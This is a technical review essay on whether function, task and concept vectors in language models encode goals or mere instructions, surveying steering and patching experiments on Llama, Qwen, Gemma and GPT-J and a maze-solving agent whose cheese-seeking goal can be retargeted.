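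Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when the pairs of prompts that share a concept also have the most similar outputs. For example, given antonyms in an open-ended format, antonyms as a quiz, and plurals in an open-ended format, a head that tracks the concept will give similar outputs for the two antonym prompts, while a head that tracks the format will give similar outputs for the two open-ended prompts.

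Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives what the paper calls a concept vector. These vectors grouped mainly by concept, but they still carried some information about format, since vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.55.

The two searches ranked mostly different heads highest. The two top-20 lists shared one head in the smaller Llama model, none in the larger Llama model, four in the smaller Qwen model and one in the larger Qwen model. The lists overlap more further down. In the smaller Llama model, the two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, whereas two random sets of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about ten. Both kinds of head are also in similar layers.

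### Three antonym vectors and the word "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues tested what the vectors do by adding them to ambiguous prompts. One prompt contained three pairs of English antonyms, then two English-to-French translations, and finally the word "salty". Without a vector, the larger Llama model followed the most recent examples, giving a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of the French *salé*, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which next tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the experimenters added antonym vectors from each format.

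| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

Of the six vectors, the function vector from English pairs raised the probability of "sweet" the most, slightly more than the concept vector from French pairs did. The function vector from French pairs also produced opposites, but in French. It produced "su" and "dou", which begin *sucré* and *doux*. The function vector from the quiz made the model open a bracket, as if to give the letter of an option, although the prompt contained no options.

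On other prompts too, function vectors had the largest effects when they came from the same format as the prompt. They often lost much of their effect when they came from a different format, especially the quiz. Concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on the format. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish pairs raised the probability of French translations almost as much as those from French pairs did. Part of these vectors therefore seems to be a general signal to answer in another language.

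The bracket may exaggerate how much of a normal function vector is about format. Opiełka and colleagues multiplied the vectors in this model by ten, which also amplified any bracket information in the quiz vector. They chose that strength because it gave the best average results on antonyms across formats. At the ordinary strength, both the bracket and the antonyms might have been less dominant.

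Another test used Spanish antonyms followed by translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors extracted from English antonyms made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, such as *muerto* ("dead") for *vivo* ("alive"). It seems that the vectors specify "give the opposite" and the prompt determines the language.

### The most causal heads are not the most abstract

Concept vectors seem closer than function vectors to the content of a goal slot, but they can't set a task on their own. They had almost no effect in prompts without examples. They worked in the ambiguous prompts because those already contained three antonym pairs, and the vector strengthened a task that the model had begun to recognise. Function vectors can trigger a task without examples, but they also encode its format.

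This split might come from the way function-vector heads are found. The usual procedure records and tests a head's output in the same format, which could favour heads tied to that format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore recorded outputs in one format and inserted them into shuffled prompts in another, for all six pairings of source and target format. In each pairing, between one and four of the five strongest heads were function-vector heads from the original search, and none was a concept-vector head.

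The trade-off may arise because the causal score measures how much a head raises the probability of one particular next token, which depends on both the concept and the format. The opposite of "salty", for example, could begin with "sweet", "su" or a bracket. A head has to combine the concept with the format to determine which of these comes next, so the score may favour such heads over more abstract ones that write "opposite" the same way every time.

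Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect the concept, which the function-vector heads then put into effect, or might belong to a backup mechanism that normally makes little difference. Disabling the concept heads would help to decide between these roles. The function vectors should become weaker if the function-vector heads rely on the concept heads, whereas disabling a backup should matter mainly when the function-vector heads are disabled too.

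### Written instructions and worked examples

A written instruction differs from a list of examples more than one list differs from another. To compare instructions with examples, Davidson and colleagues had a large Llama model write instructions for about 50 tasks, such as "Reverse the semantic meaning" for antonyms. They then looked for the attention heads that matter when a smaller model follows these instructions.

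Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in their prompts, but these prompts had no answers, so the experimenters instead replaced the instruction with text of similar length and probability that didn't describe the task. They used random-looking token sequences, Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks. They then measured each head's causal indirect effect as before. In the best models, the resulting vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no instruction or examples.

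In the Llama models with 3 billion parameters, seven heads were in both the top 20 for instructions and the top 20 for examples. In those with 8 billion, four were. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the models use some of the same heads for both. But most of the important heads differ, and the effect of instructions is less concentrated in a few heads. In the four main models, the ten strongest heads for examples had average effects about three to six times as large as the ten strongest for instructions.

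The heads aren't interchangeable either. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors, using the heads found with one kind of prompt (instructions or examples) and the average outputs recorded with the other. All of these did worse than the ordinary vectors, but using the instruction heads with outputs recorded from examples usually lowered performance less than the reverse. The instruction heads seem to play a small part in learning from examples, while the example heads seem less useful for following instructions.

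Adding both vectors together worked better than adding either one alone in three of the four main models. Each vector may hold information that the other lacks, but the gain could also come from the stronger intervention. To check this, the experimenters added the same vector twice, which worked about as well as adding both in some models and tests. The gain from combining them is therefore weaker evidence for two different representations than the difference between the heads is.

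One result favours a common mechanism after the vector is formed. Raw models are worse than post-trained models at forming a vector from instructions. Yet in three raw models, vectors taken from their post-trained versions raised accuracy almost as much as in the post-trained versions. Those raw models could evidently use an instruction vector better than they could produce one. Davidson and colleagues also say their results can't rule out a common representation that their method fails to find.

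### Templates that already ask for the task

The largest study of transfer between wordings seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?" for antonyms. Nadaf extracted a vector from each template and tested it in the other seven. Across six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this made 4,032 source-target pairs.

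The table shows results for the base Llama-3.1-8B model on the nine tasks where the vectors worked reasonably well. The last two columns use the best layer and strength that Nadaf found.

| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Synonym | 20% | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Name the capital | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
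| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Colour of an object | 3% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 45% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Write in capitals | 7% | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| First letter | 17% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

Changing the template usually reduced performance only slightly. The average loss was about four percentage points in this model and between two and six in the others. Vectors transferred as well between templates of different styles, such as a question and a line of code, as between templates of the same style. Most failures came from source templates whose vectors had worked badly from the start.

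However, every template names its task or makes it obvious. When Nadaf adds an antonym vector to "What is the antonym of X?", the prompt already asks for an antonym. The experiment therefore tests whether the vector can strengthen a request. Testing whether it can redirect the model would require a prompt that asks for something else, like the sentence that called for a synonym. Consistent with this, accuracy with the vector correlated strongly across tasks with accuracy on the bare prompt (r between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the model), and the vector helped most where the model could already do what the prompt asked.

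Strengthening can still make a large difference, as the rise from 8% to 66.5% on capitals shows. Llama-3.1-8B gets 84% on that task with five examples, so it can produce most of the capitals. A raw model may continue a bare question in many ways other than answering it, and the vector may do little more than make a short answer more likely.

The method of extraction also favours transfer. Nadaf took the model's average state on prompts with examples and subtracted its average state on bare prompts with the same template:

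v = average state with examples − average state without examples

Subtracting one average from the other cancels out whatever the template contributes to both. Opiełka and colleagues made no such subtraction. They also compared formats that differ much more than Nadaf's templates, because theirs included multiple-choice questions and Nadaf's did not.

Nadaf argues that the vectors are instructions to compute something rather than pushes towards particular answers. Even vectors with more than 90% accuracy decoded to meaningless fragments such as "aday" and "oman", which extends what Todd and colleagues saw with French to more tasks and models. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though the right answer was among the ten most probable decoded tokens in at most 10% of cases at any layer. For capitals in the raw Llama model, the best vector reached 88% accuracy,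 but decoding found the answer only 5.6% of the time.

That comparison is less striking than it looks. The decoding used the model's states without the vector, when the model usually wouldn't have answered correctly anyway. It also covered only the next token, while for most tasks the accuracy score counted an answer anywhere in the first five tokens. A more powerful decoder recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. The meaningless fragments are better evidence for Nadaf's conclusion, because they come from the vectors themselves.

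### Replacing the examples instead of the last token

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, conclude that models don't store the task in any single place and that what they store is tied to the form of the output. They gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of one task and replaced some of its internal states with averages from prompts for another task. Replacing the state at a single position didn't switch the task in any of the 28 layers. Replacing the states at every token of the examples, after layer 8, switched the model from repeating a word to writing it in capitals in 96% of trials. The rate was 94% when they replaced only the states at the example answers, and 0% when they replaced only those at the example inputs.

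The 0% result is compatible with the function vector experiments. Cheng and Zhang replaced states at the last token of the examples, at a separator and at the first token of the query. Function vectors and task vectors act at the last token of the whole prompt, where attention heads have already gathered information from the examples. When five examples show the task, replacing the state at one token leaves plenty of evidence for the original task. The study shows that none of these earlier positions controls the task on its own, but a single state at the end of the prompt still could.

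The 96% figure comes from one of the best pairs of tasks. The average over all 56 ordered pairs was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Some of those seven may overstate the effect. For example, moving the capitalization task into prompts about doubling numbers succeeded every time, but capitalizing a number leaves it unchanged, so a model that just copied the number would have passed.

The evidence about format comes from pairs in which the operation stays the same and only the form of the answer changes.

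| Change in the form of the answer | Transfer |
|---|---|
| "WORD" to "WORD." | 0% |
| "5" to "five" | 0% |
| "word word" to "word, word" | 90% |
| "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad" | 100% |
| "positive" and "negative" to "+" and "−" | 55% |

Cheng and Zhang infer that the example tokens hold templates for the output instead of abstract tasks. The results for a full stop and for "five" support this, but those for "good" and "bad" suggest that the templates can be fairly abstract. Some failures also have a simpler explanation, which is that the method copies states position by position and so works less well when the answers in the two prompts have different numbers of tokens. Shuffling the positions cut transfer on one of the best pairs from 95% to 55%, so alignment matters. The paper's evidence on token counts is mixed. Repeating a word transferred perfectly to a task that also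 required two copies and not at all to one that required three, but some pairs with matching counts failed.

These experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and mostly ten test inputs per pair, so they provide little evidence about larger models. They are mainly relevant here to how the model fills a supposed slot. About a third of the way through the network, the information still seems to be spread over the example answers, in a form that depends on what those answers look like.

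The form of the answer also matters for a harder linguistic task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) extracted vectors for finding the word that negates a sentence and for finding the part of the sentence it negates. The vectors restored about 80–90% of the models' ability on the first task but only 0–50% on the second, depending on the model and on whether it had to copy the negated words, bracket them or give the last one. The test sentences combined words in new ways but used "not", "no" or "n't" followed by the negated part, so they don't show how well the vectors would work on unfamiliar constructions.

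### How nearly orthogonal vectors can have the same effect

If the antonym vectors from two formats point in unrelated directions, it may seem that they can't represent the same thing. But cosine similarity compares whole vectors, and the part that specifies the concept may be only a small part of each. Suppose that a vector is the sum of a concept part and a format part:

v = c(concept) + f(format)

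Let all these parts be orthogonal to each other. If each vector has length 1, the squared lengths of its two parts add up to 1. Say that the format part accounts for 0.9 and the concept part for 0.1. Then:

- Two concepts in one format share only f, so their cosine similarity is 0.9.
- One concept in two formats shares only c, so the cosine similarity is 0.1.

The first number matches the average of 0.90 that Opiełka and colleagues found among prompts with the same type of question, and the second means the vectors are nearly orthogonal. Yet in this example the concept part, c, is the same in every format. If c determines the procedure in later layers and f determines the form of the answer, both antonym vectors will make the model compute an opposite, though the answer may be an English word with one and a French word or a letter with the other.

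Opiełka and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the vectors contain no shared concept that can be read out the same way across formats. The arithmetic shows that near-orthogonality alone doesn't establish this. A better test would average the vectors for all seven concepts in each format, subtract that average from each vector to remove f, and compare what remains. Nadaf's subtraction similarly removes part of the format, which may be one reason those vectors transferred so well.

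Patching between formats suggests that they share something. When Opiełka and colleagues inserted a head's average output from quiz prompts into shuffled English pairs, the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. When they patched from English pairs to the quiz, the largest effect was only 0.02. Answering the quiz apparently requires information about options and letters that open-ended pairs don't supply, while shuffled pairs already show the model that it should answer with a word.

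Vectors could also have the same effect without sharing any part at all. A network's layers are nonlinear, so they can respond to either of two unrelated signals. For example, a procedure might start whenever

a · v > 1 or b · v > 1

where a and b are orthogonal directions. The vectors 2a and 2b both start it if a and b have length 1, although their cosine similarity is zero. Nadaf cites a case in which Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code. It is hard to explain so many through one shared direction. If 800 vectors are exactly orthogonal, the squares of their cosine similarities with any one direction add up to at most 1, so a typical similarity can be no more than about 0.035.

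Similar vectors can also behave differently. In Nadaf's data, the similarity between vectors from two templates explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in transfer beyond what the task already explained. Measuring similarity is therefore a poor substitute for adding a vector to the model and observing the result.

### Where this leaves the slot

According to the simplest slot hypothesis, the function vector is the slot's content, and that content is the task alone. The quiz and French vectors count against this because they also carry instructions about the answer's form, which changed what the model did. The concept vectors don't support it either, because although their content is closer to what a slot should hold, changing that content doesn't install a new task.

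Defenders of a goal slot can argue that it sits later in the network, where vectors from different formats might converge. Davidson and colleagues found some evidence for this: in the heads shared by instructions and examples, the two kinds of prompt produced more similar outputs in later layers. Other work, described earlier, found that early layers rotate task vectors towards directions relevant to the task. An experimenter could test the idea by adding antonym vectors from several formats to the same prompt and comparing the model's states a few layers later. If those states could replace each other without changing the concept or the form of the answer, they would be a better candidate for the slot than the function vector.

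The instruction reading doesn't need this extra step. A complete instruction usually specifies the form of the answer, and the same request in two languages may share few words. It would be natural for the vectors to differ in the same way and still start some of the same procedures. This reading doesn't predict concept vectors, but it is compatible with them, since a model can represent what a task is about without using that representation to decide what to do.

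Whether the format is part of the task depends on what the vector is supposed to represent. Producing "flat" and choosing "(b)" are different mappings from inputs to outputs, so vectors that represent mappings should differ between the two. The goal of finding the opposite would be the same in both cases, with the word and the letter as two ways to reach it. But the quiz vector made the model open a bracket after "salty", even though there were no lettered options and the bracket did not help it produce an opposite.

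## Whether the vector governs more than the next answer

A goal that guides a series of actions has to persist from one action to the next, as a driver's goal of reaching Seattle persists through a stop for petrol. An instruction such as "give the opposite of this word" can lapse once the model has written the word. How long a vector's effect lasts is therefore evidence about whether it encodes a goal or an instruction. A lasting effect would fit both readings, because some instructions also last, such as "answer in French from now on". But an effect that ends with the next answer is hard to reconcile with a goal, at least one that the vector holds by itself.

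### The sentence that turned French

The most striking sign of a lasting effect came when Todd and colleagues applied the French vector to the sentence asking for a synonym of "link". After "lien", GPT-J continued with "et le mot 'lien' peut être compris comme un synonyme", which roughly restates the English sentence in French.

However, they added the vector again at every token the model generated, as they did with the antonym sentences, so the case doesn't show that a single injection has a lasting effect. Repeated addition doesn't sustain every task either. When they added the capitals vector in the same way, GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with "you think of Amsterdam" and then returned to ordinary prose about other Dutch cities. Perhaps the tasks differ because any next word can be French, but few sentences call for a second capital.

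If the experimenters had added the French vector only once, later words could still have come out in French for two reasons. First, a language model reads its own output, and once the text contains "lien, et le mot", French is the natural continuation with or without a vector. Second, the model caches the keys and values that its attention heads computed at earlier positions, which determine how much attention each position receives and what it contributes. An edit at the last prompt token changes what the cache holds for that position, so later tokens can keep drawing on the edit. Only in this second case would the injected state itself have lasted. A simple control for the first would be to type the same French words into an unedited prompt and see how often GPT-J continues in French.

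### Where a usable vector forms

The most detailed study of how task vectors appear and disappear is *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, by Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. They used Hendel and colleagues' method on prompts with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output, so each task vector was the model's state at the colon just before the answer.

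As the number of examples in the prompt rose from none to 32, accuracy with the vector rose roughly in step with accuracy with the examples themselves for most tasks. The exceptions among the 14 simple tasks were two that involve counting. Given "snake, gold, indigo", for instance, the model had to say how many of the words were colours. All three Gemma models got much better at this with more examples in the prompt, but the vector never recovered half of their 32-example accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single state may not capture or may not be able to restart.

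They then tried the other tokens that appear in every example: the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A". States copied from these positions to the matching positions in a new prompt restored almost nothing on most tasks. Yet a linear classifier could use almost any of these states to identify which of the 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated, with nearly perfect accuracy once the model had read a full example. Accuracy stayed high even on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, where the classifier could not rely on different tasks using different words.

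The model thus carries a fairly continuous record of which task it is doing, but rarely forms a vector that can transfer the task until it is about to answer. Li and colleagues call the record "inert" and the vector "just-in-time". However, they could partly restore some tasks by taking the state from the colon after "Q" and inserting it at the colon before the answer, so the right information was sometimes present earlier, where the model made little use of it.

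A classifier's success shows that the information is present in the continuous record, but not that the record is a lasting goal, as a defender of the goal slot might argue. The record would count as a goal only if changing it changed the model's behaviour. When Li and colleagues copied the record from one position at a time, the model mostly failed to do the task, as it did when Cheng and Zhang replaced single states among the examples. A fairer test would change the record at many positions together.

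### Longer answers

To find out how far one injection reaches, Li and colleagues built ten tasks with longer answers and six that chain different tasks together. The longer tasks included giving the antonyms of three words, reversing a list and picking out its first and last items. They overwrote the state at the colon once and scored each part of the answer separately. For this analysis they kept only questions the model had answered entirely correctly with eight examples, so a drop in accuracy along the answer suggests a limit of the vector rather than of the model's ability.

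On some of the repeated and list-wide tasks, the single injection was enough for the model to complete the whole answer correctly. On others, accuracy fell from one item to the next, and sometimes only the first item was correct. With chains of different tasks, the vector worked only for the first task in every model. Function vectors in Qwen3 showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3 without examples, possibly because the vectors were too weak compared with the model's own states.

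A vector that can make a model reverse five words encodes more than a push towards one answer, though some of the accuracy on later words may come from the text, since a half-reversed list suggests how to finish it. The vector seems to have a scope, which may be a whole list, as in the instruction "reverse these five words", or a single word, as in "give the opposite of the first word".

### One chain, word by word

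One of the chains requires an antonym, then a capital, then a French translation, so the correct answer for "upper, Greece, artists" is "lower, Athens, artistes". When the colon's state is taken from a prompt with eight such examples and inserted into a new prompt with none, the answer develops as follows.

1. At the colon, the injected state combines with the query, which attention heads fetch from earlier in the prompt. The model writes "lower".
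2. The model writes a comma. The experimenters do nothing here, so the state at the comma depends on the three inputs, the word "lower" and whatever the edited colon still contributes.
3. The next word should be "Athens". Nothing in the visible text asks for a capital, and the colon's contribution is rarely enough, so the model usually gets this word wrong.
4. The same problem arises at the next comma, where the model would have to switch to French to write "artistes".

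When the eight examples are in the prompt, attention heads at each comma can attend to them and retrieve information about what comes next. To check that the model forms its later task vectors at the commas, Li and colleagues took prompts without examples and inserted at the commas either the colon's state or the state from the matching comma in a prompt with examples. The table gives average accuracy over the chains.

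| Model | Next answer, colon's state | Next answer, matching comma's state | Later answers, matching comma's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.4% | 45.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.4% | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.3% | 41.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.1% | 29.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.4% | 24.8% | 1.6% |

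A comma's state helps with one answer but is almost useless for later ones. This result extends Tikhonov and colleagues' finding on car advertisements to more models and to tasks unrelated to each other. The comma vectors still did worse than vectors for the same tasks on their own, so Li and colleagues suggest that a full description of each subtask is spread over the colon and the comma.

The colon may hold some information about the rest of the chain. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the vector for giving an antonym as the first step of a chain was close to the vector for giving an antonym alone, but distinguishable from it. The difference could be a trace of the later steps, or it could come from the other words in the prompts. Whatever its source, it didn't make the model carry out those steps.

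### When one edit does last

Other kinds of steering vector can have lasting effects after a single use. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with vectors for behaviours such as refusing harmful requests or being polite. Each vector was the difference between a model's average states on examples with and without the behaviour, and was added only for a short stretch starting at the last prompt token. Steering a single token often kept much of the effect of steering every token, and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

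In one example, the edited model began with "Sorry" and continued refusing, but the word "Sorry" may largely explain the rest of the refusal. The results on mathematics problems are harder to explain by the opening words. The model had to reason first and then give its final answer either in a box or in plain text, and an edit made before the reasoning began still influenced the format of that answer.

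Zhu and Zhu also show how an edit can keep working without any further action. Leaving out some technical details, an attention head's output is a weighted average of the values at earlier positions:

output = (sum of weight × value) / (sum of weights)

Suppose the last prompt token has weight 2 and value 1, and all the other tokens together have weight 1 and value 0. (Real values are vectors, and these numbers are invented.) Adding a word with weight 1 and value 4 to the prompt gives an output of (2 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 4 = 1.5. Changing the last token's weight to 3 and its value to 2 instead gives (3 × 2) / 4, which is also 1.5. The edited token contributes as much to the output as the original token and the added word together, and it stays in the cache, where later tokens can attend to it.

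Zhu and Zhu prove that such an edit exists, under mild conditions, for one head in one layer with everything else held fixed. The match becomes less exact as the state reading the cache changes, and it does not make the edited model equivalent to the prompted one. Still, the result offers a way for one edit to last without a goal, because the edit works like an invisible word at the end of the prompt.

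In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) changed the cached keys and values at one position in every layer, before the model had written anything, to encourage step-by-step reasoning. The average answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model grew from 156 tokens to 297, compared with 175 when the prompt asked the model to think step by step. Here too, the text may prolong the edit's effect, because an answer that opens with "Step 1" will probably have a step 2.

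The experiments with free-running text can't separate the two routes, as Zhu and Zhu say of their own. *VERS* (2026) separates them for a vector that reduces expressions of doubt in a model that reasons at length. The experimenters inserted the vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, and its effect did not fade as the answer grew. They then ran 789 finished answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with the edits and once without, keeping the text the same. Any change at the unedited tokens had to come through the cache, and that change was very small. For that vector at least, the steady effect came mostly from repeating the edit and from the text the model had already written.

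None of these three studies injected a function vector or task vector once and tracked its effect through a long piece of reasoning. That experiment would give the most direct evidence on the goal-slot interpretation, and the results closest to it are mixed.

### Injecting at several layers

Li and colleagues changed one token at one layer, and they say their conclusions depend on how well such interventions work. A task that seems to fade might be stored across several layers. Overwriting a middle layer could also destroy some of what earlier layers had computed, such as a running count.

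There is some evidence that one layer misses part of the task. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, gave every layer of GPT-J its own vector, built from the average outputs of that layer's heads:

v(ℓ,t) = sum over the heads j in layer ℓ of w(ℓ,j) × ā(ℓ,j,t)

One variant of the function vector used a weight for each of GPT-J's 448 heads, learned by gradient descent, instead of choosing ten heads and counting them equally. With no examples in the prompt, its accuracy on antonyms was 53.5%, compared with 35.2% for an ordinary function vector. Accuracy rose from 23.4% to 53.5% on translation into French, and from 29.3% to 66.4% on naming the company behind a product. The method had the best score in 29 of 30 comparisons. But the training rewarded right answers, so the weights may have produced a better signal than GPT-J forms on its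 own. Every answer was also a single token, so the results don't show how long the vector's effect lasts.

Copying ordinary vectors to more places doesn't have the same effect. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained vectors usually reinforced each other across several positions or layers, but vectors extracted from prompts did not. Dong and colleagues inserted vectors at every arrow in prompts with one to three examples. In most task categories, this changed accuracy by less than two percentage points compared with the usual single vector.

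Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether the network turns an injected function vector into a state that persists without the vector. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had built an independent representation of the task, removing the vector should have made little difference. In two models and four word tasks, early subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect. The effect remained only when they subtracted the vector late, at depths where unrelated vectors also began to influence the answer.

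In a related test, Shih and colleagues started from prompts with shuffled examples and replaced the state at the last token with the state from the correct prompt. Replacing it at every layer from the chosen one upwards made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts, but replacing it at the chosen layer alone produced less than 2% of that gain. The task may normally depend on information that attention heads add at successive layers. However, they had chosen the layer because function vectors worked well there, and the replacement might have worked better at a layer nearer the middle, where Hendel and colleagues got their best results.

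The same paper contains an example of an internal value that later steps do use. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one state but left the written token alone. The model applied the next move to the changed value 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other. In the second version, it followed the altered course on about 86% of items at each of the next three states. Each new state also appears in the text, so the text helps to carry the change forward. Even so, the model used the edited value as its current state and computed later states from it, which is more than anyone has shown for a function vector.

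Multi-step reasoning may have no convenient layer at which to add a vector. In *CoT Vectors*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference that a written chain of reasoning makes to a model's states when it gives the answer. Adding this average at the best layers, at every step of a new solution, improved accuracy by 2.4 points in one model and 1.1 in another. The gains came from early and late layers. In the middle layers, where vectors for simple tasks work best, the vector helped little or did harm. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the middle-layer states varying too much between problems for an average to be useful.

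### A goal that forms again when needed

Defenders of the slot can reasonably reply that a network could store a lasting goal across many tokens or layers and form a usable vector only when it has to act. The driver on the way to Seattle similarly keeps the destination in memory but thinks about it only at junctions. Li and colleagues speculate that models may not set up a task until they need it because doing so earlier would waste capacity. On this view, the vector at the colon is like the driver's thought about the next turn, and its short life isn't evidence against a lasting goal.

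The reply preserves the idea of a lasting goal but drops the claim that the function vector is that goal. It also needs evidence that the model stores something. In the chain that ends with "artistes", the eight examples stay in the prompt and the model can attend to them at every comma, so it could finish the chain without storing a goal.

An experimenter could test for the difference by letting the model process the examples and the query as usual and then, after it writes "lower", blocking all later tokens from attending to the examples. The states at the query and the colon would remain, along with any information stored in them. If the model could no longer write "Athens", it must have been attending to the examples again. If it could, it would have already stored the rest of the chain. Even then, three tasks in the right order are only a plan, and a model can have a plan without having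 a goal that the tasks serve.

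## Whether any objective stands behind the vector

Evidence of an objective would come from how a model chooses between different ways of achieving it. One-word tasks such as giving an antonym, naming a capital or translating a word offer no such choice. Neither does a longer task if the prompt fixes every step, for example by asking for an antonym, then a capital, then a French word. So even if a vector reliably switches the model between these tasks, we can't conclude that it changed an objective.

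### Blocking the usual route

The maze with a blocked corridor would test for an objective, and a fuller version would also switch the agent from one goal to another. In that version, the agent is in a building with a red door and a blue door. Experimenters record one vector while the agent walks to the red door and another while it walks to the blue one. They then insert the blue-door vector while the agent is walking to the red door, and close the corridor that normally leads to the blue one. What the agent does next depends on whether the vector supplies an objective or only an instruction.

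| What the vector supplies | Corridor open | Corridor closed, detour leads towards the door | Corridor closed, detour first leads away from the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of moves | Arrives | Walks into the barrier | Walks into the barrier |
| A reflex of stepping towards the blue door | Arrives | Arrives | Gets stuck |
| An end that a planner serves | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives |

The test needs three controls. The agent must be able to solve the blocked layout when told to go to the blue door, or a failure would reflect only a lack of ability. The layout must be new, so that the agent can't have memorized the detour. A random vector of the same length should not have the same effect.

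A test for an objective would have to make the system work out the means for itself, over several steps. Choosing from a list of options would not be enough. Suppose a vector makes a model choose the cheapest of three train fares. The choice changes when the fares do, but this could happen without an objective, because "name the option with the smallest number" is also a mapping from inputs to outputs, much like picking the last item of a list.

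None of the function vector experiments described so far did this. Researchers have tried parts of it on small agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which actions to take.

### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that receives a picture of a maze and chooses one move at a time. Other researchers had trained it to reach a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

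Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide at some square. Using three distances, they could predict whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. A planner would have little reason to use straight-line distance, because it can't walk through walls. They infer that the network has several goals that depend on context, and that cheese nearby in the picture activates the goal of pursuing it.

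About halfway through the network, its state consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers visually identified 11 channels whose high values mark the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with those from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely move at the fork changed. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

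Next, they changed a single number. Setting one of the 32,768 activations at that layer, in channel 55, to +5.5 often made the network walk to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the probability of each move on the direct path to a target square and calculated the geometric mean:

normalised path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 over all target squares when they edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-move averages, not success rates. On a ten-step path, a constant 0.647 per move gives a 1.3% chance of going straight to the target, and 0.695 gives 2.6%, although the network could still get there after a pause or a wrong turn. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other circuits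 that track cheese. The edits also worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

Each whole vector steered the network when added or when subtracted, but not both. The researchers made a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting those from the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it did not make the network more likely to do so. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the network more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to do so. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

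Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goal representations are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". But the retargeting edits may have changed where the network represents the cheese as being, without changing its pursuit of cheese. The cheese vector fits this interpretation, since subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the network's view. When the researchers copied in channels from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the network did not head for that position, just as it often does not head for real cheese in such places.

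On the other hand, a position can be the goal of a system that finds routes, and Wentworth's proposal would let an engineer retarget a search by setting its input. Edits to channel 55 redirected the network in several mazes with different walls, and a stored list of moves could not have worked in all of them. Reaching a square in a maze often requires moving away from it first, so the network does more than step towards a marked square.

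The experiment comes closer to testing for an objective than anything in the function vector literature, but it can't include the blocked-corridor test. These mazes have no loops, so only one path connects any two squares, and blocking it would make the target unreachable. The experimenters also made the edit at every step, so the network did not have to keep the new target in memory.

### Changing the route to the same place

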